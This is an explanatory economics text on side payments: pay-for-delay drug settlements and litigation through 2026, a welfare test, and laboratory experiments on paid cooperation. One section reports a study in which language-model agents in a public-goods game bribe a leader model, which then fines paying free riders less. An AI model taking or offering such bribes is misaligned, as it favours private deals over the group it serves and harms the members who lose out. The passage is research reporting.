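The FTC asked the Court to presume that reverse payments are illegal. The Court refused and told judges to apply the "rule of reason", which means weighing a deal's harm to competition against its justifications. Judges should consider how large the payment is, how it compares with the legal costs the payer expected, and whether it pays for genuine services. The Court was less concerned about payments that only reflect saved legal costs or the fair value of services. A large unexplained payment suggests that the patent holder has serious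 doubts about its patent, so a court can usually judge the deal without ruling on the patent.

In the table above, the payment reveals the delay, because entry after five years needs no payment and the generic maker has to receive more the longer it waits. But a payment need not be in cash. The patent holder can promise not to sell its own generic version, known as an authorised generic, so that the challenger faces less competition when it enters. According to IPWatchdog's *In FY 2012, Branded Drug Firms Increased the Use of Pay-for-Delay Settlements* (2013), nearly half of the suspect deals in fiscal 2012 may have included such a promise.

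US drug companies must file their patent settlements with the FTC, whose counts suggest that open payments have become rarer. Camden's *FTC Staff Report Summarizes Recent Pay-for-Delay Settlements* lists 28 potential pay-for-delay deals among 156 settlements in fiscal 2011. The number of potential deals rose to 40 the next year, then fell to 29 among 145 settlements in fiscal 2013, the year of the ruling. Healthcare Dive reported that 30 of 232 settlements in fiscal 2016 combined compensation with a delay, but that in 29 of them the compensation covered legal costs. These counts may miss payments hidden in other terms.

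### What the delay cost buyers of one drug

The FTC also reports the annual sales of the drugs involved, such as $8.3 billion for the 31 drugs in the 2012 deals. These sales don't measure the harm, because buyers would have spent part of that money even with generic competition. Estimating the harm requires working out when each generic would otherwise have arrived and what it would have cost.

A Boston jury did this in May 2026 for Amitiza, a constipation drug sold by Takeda. In 2014, Takeda and its partner Sucampo had settled with Par, which agreed to wait until January 2021 to sell its generic and then pay half of its gross profit on it as a royalty. *Lessons from Landmark Jury Verdict in Amitiza Reverse Payment Antitrust Case*, an account by the law firm Katten, explains why the buyers called this a payment to Par. The royalty would fall to 15% if one more generic appeared and to nothing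 if two did. Takeda would lose royalties by selling an authorised generic, so Par could expect to have the generic market to itself.

The jury agreed that this was a large and unjustified payment, and found that a generic would have arrived in April 2018 without the deal. It put the overcharges at about $475 million for wholesalers and other direct buyers, $347 million for five retailers and $63 million for insurers and other final payers. The total is about $885 million for a 33-month delay, or about $27 million a month. Raymond reported for Reuters that the buyers' lawyers valued the alleged payoff to Par at $210 million. On these figures, buyers lost over four times what Par received.

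Overcharges correspond to the 12 that customers in the first example paid on the units they still bought. They leave out the harm to patients who went without the drug. It can also be hard to tell who ultimately paid. Law360's *Takeda Says Rebates, Subsidies Cut $885M IBS Drug Verdict* describes a dispute over whether to reduce the award because Takeda's rebates and Medicare subsidies had lowered the health plans' costs. If a subsidy covered part of the overcharge, taxpayers paid that part.

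Takeda denies wrongdoing and plans to appeal. It argues that the deal increased competition, because the last patents run until October 2027. It also says that Par entered 17 months before it had approval for its own generic, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda*. The defence is sound in principle, but its success depends on what would have happened without the deal. The deal helped buyers if Par could not have sold anything before 2022, but hurt them if the jury was right about April 2018.

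### The legal position in 2026

The Amitiza verdict was the first trial win for private plaintiffs in a pay-for-delay case, after three wins for drug companies. US law triples damages for direct buyers, which could raise the total to about $2.5 billion.

Other courts have let similar claims proceed. In February 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim that Takeda paid TWi $9.5 million to delay a generic version of Dexilant, a reflux drug, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drugmakers Fail to Shed Collusion Claims From Walgreens, Kroger* (2026). In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey allowed a case over the cancer drug Revlimid to continue in *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Hospitals and insurers allege that its maker, Celgene, kept the market to itself for years and then shared it with a few generic companies,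 which could charge especially high prices. The judge accepted that those higher prices can count as a payment. If the allegations are true, buyers funded the payment as well as suffering the delay.

Buyers have also lost some of these lawsuits. Fierce Pharma's *BMS prevails in antitrust lawsuit over its defense of multiple myeloma blockbuster* reports that Bristol-Myers Squibb, which now owns Celgene, won a suit over another of its cancer drugs. The suit included claims of nine-figure reverse payments. Law360's *3rd Circ. Upholds Dismissal Of Lipitor Pay-To-Delay Case* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case over the cholesterol drug Lipitor because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

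### Paying the person who hands out fines

People who lose from a deal may also belong to the same group as those who make it. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied this with artificial agents that shared a public fund. Each group had five players, all run by the same language model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into the fund. Each point in the fund paid every player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game, so contributing left the contributor with fewer points but raised the group's total.

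One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others. Fined points left the game. In some games, players could also send each other points with a private note. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the sender.

When the return is 0.3, a bribe can appeal to both sides. A member who keeps all 10 points gains 7, because she gives up only 3 from the fund. The leader and the three other members lose 3 each. If the leader's fines would otherwise make her contribute, a bribe of between 3 and 7 points leaves both her and the leader better off, while the other three members lose 9 points in total.

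Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games. They gave leaders one of three instructions: to maximise their own earnings, to maximise the group's earnings as well, or to put the group first if the two conflicted. In some games, everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's replies and the fines. Average group earnings per round were:

| Model and leader's instructions | No payments, not disclosed | Payments, not disclosed | Payments, disclosed | Paying free rider, not disclosed | Paying free rider, disclosed |
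|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

A group that put nothing into the fund and paid no fines would earn 50. Without disclosure, allowing payments lowered earnings by 5.5% to 8.4% in the Luna groups, because members contributed less and leaders who sought only their own earnings imposed larger fines. Among members who contributed nothing, those leaders fined the ones who offered no payment an average of 7.7 points and the ones who offered a payment 1.8. Leaders told to put the group first also imposed smaller fines on members who paid, averaging 0.7 points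 compared with 2.3 for those who didn't. Without disclosure, these gaps appeared at every level of contribution, but they don't prove that the payments caused the leniency, because members chose whether to pay.

Haiku members rarely tried to pay the leader. When leaders sought only their own earnings, allowing payments still lowered earnings by 11.5%, because members contributed less and the leaders fined them more. Under the other Haiku leaders, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

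The last two columns show the results of replacing one member with a program that never contributed and offered the leader one point each round. Earnings fell in every row, usually by more than the missing contributions could explain.

Disclosure made this worse. With the paying free rider present, it lowered earnings by 4% to 15% in five of the six rows, and the change in the sixth was not statistically significant. Under two of the three kinds of Luna leader, members cut their contributions by at least half, and offers to the leader rose at least ninefold. Members could see that paying the leader worked, but they couldn't replace the leader. By contrast, when drug companies disclose their settlements to the FTC, the FTC can sue them. Without the free rider, disclosure raised earnings by 9% in Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first. The study disclosed everything at once, so we can't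 tell whether members reacted to the bribes, the fines or each other's low contributions.

### A test that counts everyone

To judge whether a deal raises welfare for everyone, add the outsiders to the earlier test. If eₖ is the change in outsider k's payoff, the total changes by

b − c + Σ eₖ.

The payment cancels out, as before. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Decide what would happen without the deal. If that is uncertain, as with a lawsuit, use the average of the possible outcomes.
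2. List everyone the deal affects, including customers, people who would stop buying, other competitors, insurers and taxpayers.
3. Estimate each party's gain or loss before any payment, and count a cost only once if one party passes it on to another.
4. Add up the gains and losses.
5. If the total rises, check whether any outsider still loses and whether anyone will compensate them.

| Deal | Payer's gain (b) | Recipient's loss (c) | Effect on outsiders | Change in total |
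|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice pays Bob to sell at the airport | 100 | 10 | 40 airport customers can buy hot dogs | At least +90 |
| An incumbent pays an entrant to stay out | 20 | 16 | Customers lose 14 | −10 |
| A patent holder pays for ten years' delay instead of going to trial | 100 | 80 | Buyers lose 70 | −50 |
| A member pays the leader to ignore 10 missing points | 7 | 3 | Three members lose 9 | −5 |

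Alice's deal passes this check only if she keeps her price the same. With Bob gone, she could charge the beach customers more, and their losses would belong in the fourth column.

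## Compare the theory with how people behave in experiments

Most of the theory so far assumes that players want as much money as possible and can work out what the others will do. Economists have tested it by letting people play for real money, with and without the option of paying each other. Binding promises to pay make people cooperate far more often. But cooperation still falls well short of what the theory predicts, and people often refuse offers that would leave them better off.

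### Two players who pay each other to cooperate

Andreoni and Varian (1999) were the first to use a prisoner's dilemma to test Varian's compensation mechanism, in which players can promise each other money only for cooperating. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, give the payoffs:

| | Second player: cooperate | Second player: defect |
|---|---|---|
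| First player: cooperate | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| First player: defect | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

The first player gains 3 by defecting and the second gains 4, whatever the other player does. The theory therefore predicts that the first player will promise 4 and the second will promise 3. These amounts leave both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Since promises had to be whole numbers, there is also an equilibrium where each promises one unit more. Cooperation is then strictly dominant for both, and they end with 5 and 8 instead of 3 and 4.

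In theory, side payments should raise the cooperation rate from 0% to 100%. In the experiment, the rate rose from 26% to about 50%.

Charness and colleagues then tested three games in which the right payments are less obvious. They recruited 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each played one of the games for 25 rounds, with partners and roles redrawn at random every round. Two-thirds of the students could promise payments and the rest could not. The payoffs are in cents, with the first player's listed first:

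| | Both cooperate | Only the first defects | Only the second defects | Both defect | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40, 52 | 52, 8 | 8, 60 | 28, 24 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 32, 52 | 40, 8 | 4, 60 | 20, 24 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 44, 36 | 52, 0 | 8, 44 | 32, 28 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Payments roughly tripled or quadrupled cooperation in every game. They worked least well in Game 3, where mutual cooperation adds 20 cents to the players' total, compared with 40 cents in the other two.

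### Which promises worked

In Game 1, the second player gains 8 cents by defecting against a cooperator, and the first player gains 12. So the first player has to promise at least 8 cents and the second at least 12. The theory also sets upper limits of 16 and 20 cents respectively, because a player who promised more could reduce the promise and still get the other to cooperate. In Game 2, both promises should be between 8 and 16 cents. In Game 3, the first player should promise between 8 and 28 cents and the second between 8 and 24, and the two promises can't be too far apart.

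More than half of the pairs of promises that students chose met these conditions. Even then, both players cooperated only 54% of the time in Game 1, 60% in Game 2 and 29% in Game 3.

One reason is that suitable promises in these games don't make cooperation dominant. Suppose the players in Game 1 promise 12 and 16. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 44 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 24 by cooperating and 28 by defecting. The second player is in a similar position, so each does best by matching the other, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In Games 1 and 2, a more elaborate argument about what players could have promised instead rules out that equilibrium, but Charness and colleagues doubted that many students would think that far.

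According to the theory, all suitable pairs of promises should work equally well. In practice, some worked much better than others. The table shows how often both players cooperated, depending on how the promises changed the gap between their payoffs from mutual cooperation:

| Effect of the promises | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They widened the gap | 40% | 47% | 23% |
| They were equal, so the gap stayed the same | 77% | 67% | 35% |
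| They narrowed the gap | 52% | 61% | 32% |

Equal promises cancel out when both players cooperate, which may make them easy to agree on without talking. In Game 2, both players promised 9 cents, one cent more than the minimum, on 27 occasions, and both cooperated on 23 of them.

Promises that narrowed the gap in payoffs made a player more likely to cooperate only when that player was the one who gained, although models of fairness suggest that such promises should work best. Each extra cent a player was promised raised their chance of cooperating by three or four percentage points, but the amount they had promised the other player had no detectable effect.

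### Offers at the exact minimum

The theory usually assumes that a player who is offered exactly the compliance price will comply, but in the experiments players often don't. In Game 1, both players cooperated after 69% of the suitable pairs of promises in which each promise was above the minimum. When at least one promise was exactly at the minimum, both cooperated in only 3 of 41 cases.

Charness and colleagues compare an offer at the minimum to a zero offer in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. If both players in Game 1 promise 12 and the second cooperates, the first gets 40 whether they cooperate or defect, but defecting reduces the second player's payoff by 32. A first player who resents the low promise can therefore punish it without reducing their own payoff.

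In *Contracting in the trust game*, Bracht (2010) tested a simpler case in which only one player could promise money. An investor chooses whether to hand money to an allocator. If he keeps it, he has 2 and she has nothing. If he invests it, the money grows to 8, and she decides whether to keep it all or split it equally. If she keeps it all, his investment gains her 8 and costs him 2, so any payment from her to him between 2 and 8 is acceptable to both.

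The experiment had 240 participants, who first played five rounds without promises. They then played ten more, in which allocators could promise at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 for investing, depending on the group. In the group with a limit of 3, investors responded as follows:

| Allocator's promise | Investors who invested | What the allocator has if she keeps the 8 and pays | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
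| 0 | 30% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 34% | 7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 93% | 5 | **4.7** |

An allocator who always kept the 8 would therefore have earned more on average by promising 3 than by promising the minimum of 2. The extra unit reduced her earnings from each deal but prevented most refusals.

Investors' responses to a promise also depended on what else the allocator could have offered. When 1 was the most she could promise, 56% of investors accepted it, compared with only about 35% when she could have promised more. Bracht suggests that investors took the highest possible promise as a sign that the allocator would split the money. Of the allocators who promised 1 under that limit, 39% did split it, and investors who accepted got about 2.6 on average, more than the 2 they would have got by refusing.

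Over the ten rounds, 40% of investors invested when no promises were possible and 69% did when the limit was 3. The groups with limits of 1 and 2 were in between, at 50% and 56%, but neither difference from the group without promises was statistically significant. Promises also seem to have replaced some voluntary sharing. Allocators split the money after 41% of investments when they couldn't promise anything and after 13% when they could promise up to 3.

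### Paying a rival not to fight

In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), two players who don't reach a deal compete for a prize of 60 francs, an experimental currency worth 30 francs to the dollar. Each spends money on the contest, and a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. The winner gets the prize, but both lose what they spent.

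In equilibrium, each player spends 15 and ends up with 15 on average. If one player, the proposer, can pay the other to give up the contest, the lowest acceptable payment is 15. She could pay up to 45 and still do as well as she would by fighting. Since she makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the theory predicts she will offer 15 and keep 45.

The 104 participants played 30 rounds with changing partners under one of three sets of rules. Some could not make payments. Others could make binding offers, so that accepting the money meant giving up the contest. In the third group, offers were not binding, and the other player, the responder, could take the money and fight anyway. The payments, spending and earnings below are in francs:

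| | No payments | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted offer | – | 15 | 0 |
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Pairs that fought | 100% | 32% | 86% |
| Average spending by each player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Predicted total earnings per pair | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Actual total earnings per pair | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Binding offers prevented about two-thirds of the fights, which accounts for 87% of the gain in earnings. But responders still refused 32% of the offers, and the refused offers averaged 23.3 francs. Refusing cost more than the theory predicted, because players spent so much on fighting that those in this group who fought ended up with only about 3.5 francs on average.

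Proposers offered much more than the predicted 15 francs. Their average offer was closer to 30, the amount that would split the gain from avoiding a fight equally. They had good reason to offer more, because responders accepted only 17% of offers between 0 and 20 francs, but 69% of those between 20 and 40 and all of those above 40. At these rates, a proposer who offers 15 can expect to earn about 11 francs, because most responders will refuse and fight. One who offers 30 can expect about 22, and one who offers just above 40 can expect nearly 20.

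These estimates are rough because each acceptance rate covers a wide range of offers. Still, they show why a stronger player should not offer the least that a money-maximising recipient would accept. She would keep more of each successful deal, but too many recipients would refuse.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta consider several explanations for the refusals. Some people may enjoy winning, since participants in earlier contests spent money to compete for a worthless prize. Responders may also have resented the proposer's advantage because she had received it by chance. In an earlier ultimatum game experiment, participants who had earned the right to propose made lower offers, and responders refused fewer of them. Some participants may also have liked to fight, because those who made low offers as proposers tended to refuse more offers as responders.

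### Offers that bind nobody

In theory, non-binding offers should have had no effect, because a responder can take the money and still enter the contest. Yet proposers offered something in 68.5% of cases, and some responders stayed out of the contest. They did so more often when the offer was larger, after 9% of offers between 0 and 20 francs, 33% of offers between 20 and 40, and 46% of those above 40.

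Total earnings were still far below those with binding offers, and responders received most of the money. Proposers averaged 4.7 francs and responders 14.0, compared with 0.7 each when no payments were possible. About 61% of the gain in earnings came from lower spending by pairs that fought anyway, rather than from fights that the offers prevented.

A stronger player without an enforceable contract may therefore still gain a little by offering money, but she can't rely on the offer to prevent a fight. Even an offer of more than two-thirds of the prize was more likely to end in a fight than in peace.

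### Unequal games without payments

To know what a payment achieves in an unequal game, one needs to know how people behave there without it. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared three games in which participants played the same partner for 40 rounds:

| | Both cooperate | Lone defector, lone cooperator | Both defect | Cooperation rate |
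|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payoffs for both | 8 each | 12, 0 | 4 each | 70% |
| High payoffs for both | 12 each | 18, 0 | 6 each | 59% |
| One player high, the other low | 12 and 8 | 18 or 12, 0 | 6 and 4 | 39% |

For players who care only about money, defection is dominant in each round of all three games, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 1.5 doesn't change which action is best. Yet people cooperated much less when their payoffs were unequal. The player with the lower payoffs was more likely to defect after both had cooperated, possibly to even out the two players' earnings, and the better-off player tended to tolerate it. Pairs rarely kept up mutual cooperation for long.

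These cooperation rates are much higher than the 11% to 18% that Charness and colleagues found without payments. One likely reason is that players who keep the same partner can reward or punish each other in later rounds. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of rates how much payments would help long-term partners.

Beckenkamp and colleagues also review older experiments, most of which found the same pattern:

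- Sheposh and Gallo (1973) tripled one player's payoffs, and cooperation fell from 39% to 31%. The disadvantaged players cooperated 25% of the time and the advantaged ones 37%.
- Talley (1974) found that knowing both players' payoffs increased cooperation in equal games and reduced it in unequal ones.
- Croson (1999) found 77.5% cooperation in an equal game and 62.5% in an unequal one, with no significant difference between the two types of player.
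- Schellenberg (1964) found no significant difference between equal and unequal games when participants played each other.

The order of moves also affects cooperation. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2006) found in *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when players chose at the same time. When players took turns, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first. Letting people opt out also increased cooperation among those who stayed in when the payoffs were equal or the disadvantaged player went first.

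Going first may be less of an advantage than the theory suggests. Gächter quotes a 2002 study by Andreoni and colleagues in which people contributed to a public good, either at the same time or in turn. In early rounds, those who went first tried to exploit their position. By the end, the "pull of fairness" was stronger, and the order of moves made little difference.

### Coase's bargain in the laboratory

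The prisoner's dilemma requires both players to give something up, but Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser had an easier problem because only one of them had to change course. Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) and Harrison and McKee (1985) tested bargains of this kind. One participant controlled which of several lotteries the pair would play and stood to gain personally by choosing one that was worse for the pair overall. Before the choice, the two could agree on a side payment. According to Charness and colleagues, these studies generally found that people could reach effective agreements.

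People bargain less successfully over things they already own. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found in 1990 that participants traded ordinary consumer goods much less than the Coase theorem predicts. They attributed this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If Bob thinks of the beach as his, he may want more than the $10 of profit he would lose by leaving. An estimate of the participation price based only on lost earnings would then be too low.

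### What the experiments leave uncertain

There is good evidence that binding promises increase cooperation. They did so in four different prisoner's dilemmas, in the trust game when the allocator could promise enough, and in the contest. There is much less evidence for large sums, large inequalities and deals with many recipients.

The stakes were small in all these experiments. The contest's prize was worth $2, and only five of the 30 rounds counted towards a participant's earnings. A responder who refused an offer of 23.3 francs and fought for an average of 3.5 therefore gave up about 11 cents in expected earnings. People might refuse less often out of pride or revenge if the offer were worth a month's wages. Charness and colleagues also chose an unusual group of students, who had high grades or studied mathematics or science, because they wanted participants likely to find the equilibrium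 payments.

The games in which only one player could pay were also less lopsided than the hot-dog sellers' game. The trust game's allocator gains up to four times what the investor loses, and the contest's proposer gains three times what the responder gives up. Alice gains ten times what Bob loses. If Bob wants a share of the gain similar to those people accepted in the laboratory, her best offer is well above $10. In the trust game, a promise of 3 gave the investor a sixth of the gain and usually worked. To give Bob the same share, Alice would have to pay $25. In the contest, the average binding offer gave the responder about 37% of the predicted gain. To match that, Alice would have to pay about $44. Both figures suggest that an offer of $11 would be risky, though neither is a forecast for a real negotiation.

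All the payment experiments described here involved pairs of players, so they can't show whether people in a group would accept a low offer because they expected others to accept, or hold out to be the last to sign. The groups of five in Baltaji and Varshney's study were made up of language models, not people. A stronger player who needs several people to cooperate has little experimental evidence on how much to offer each one.
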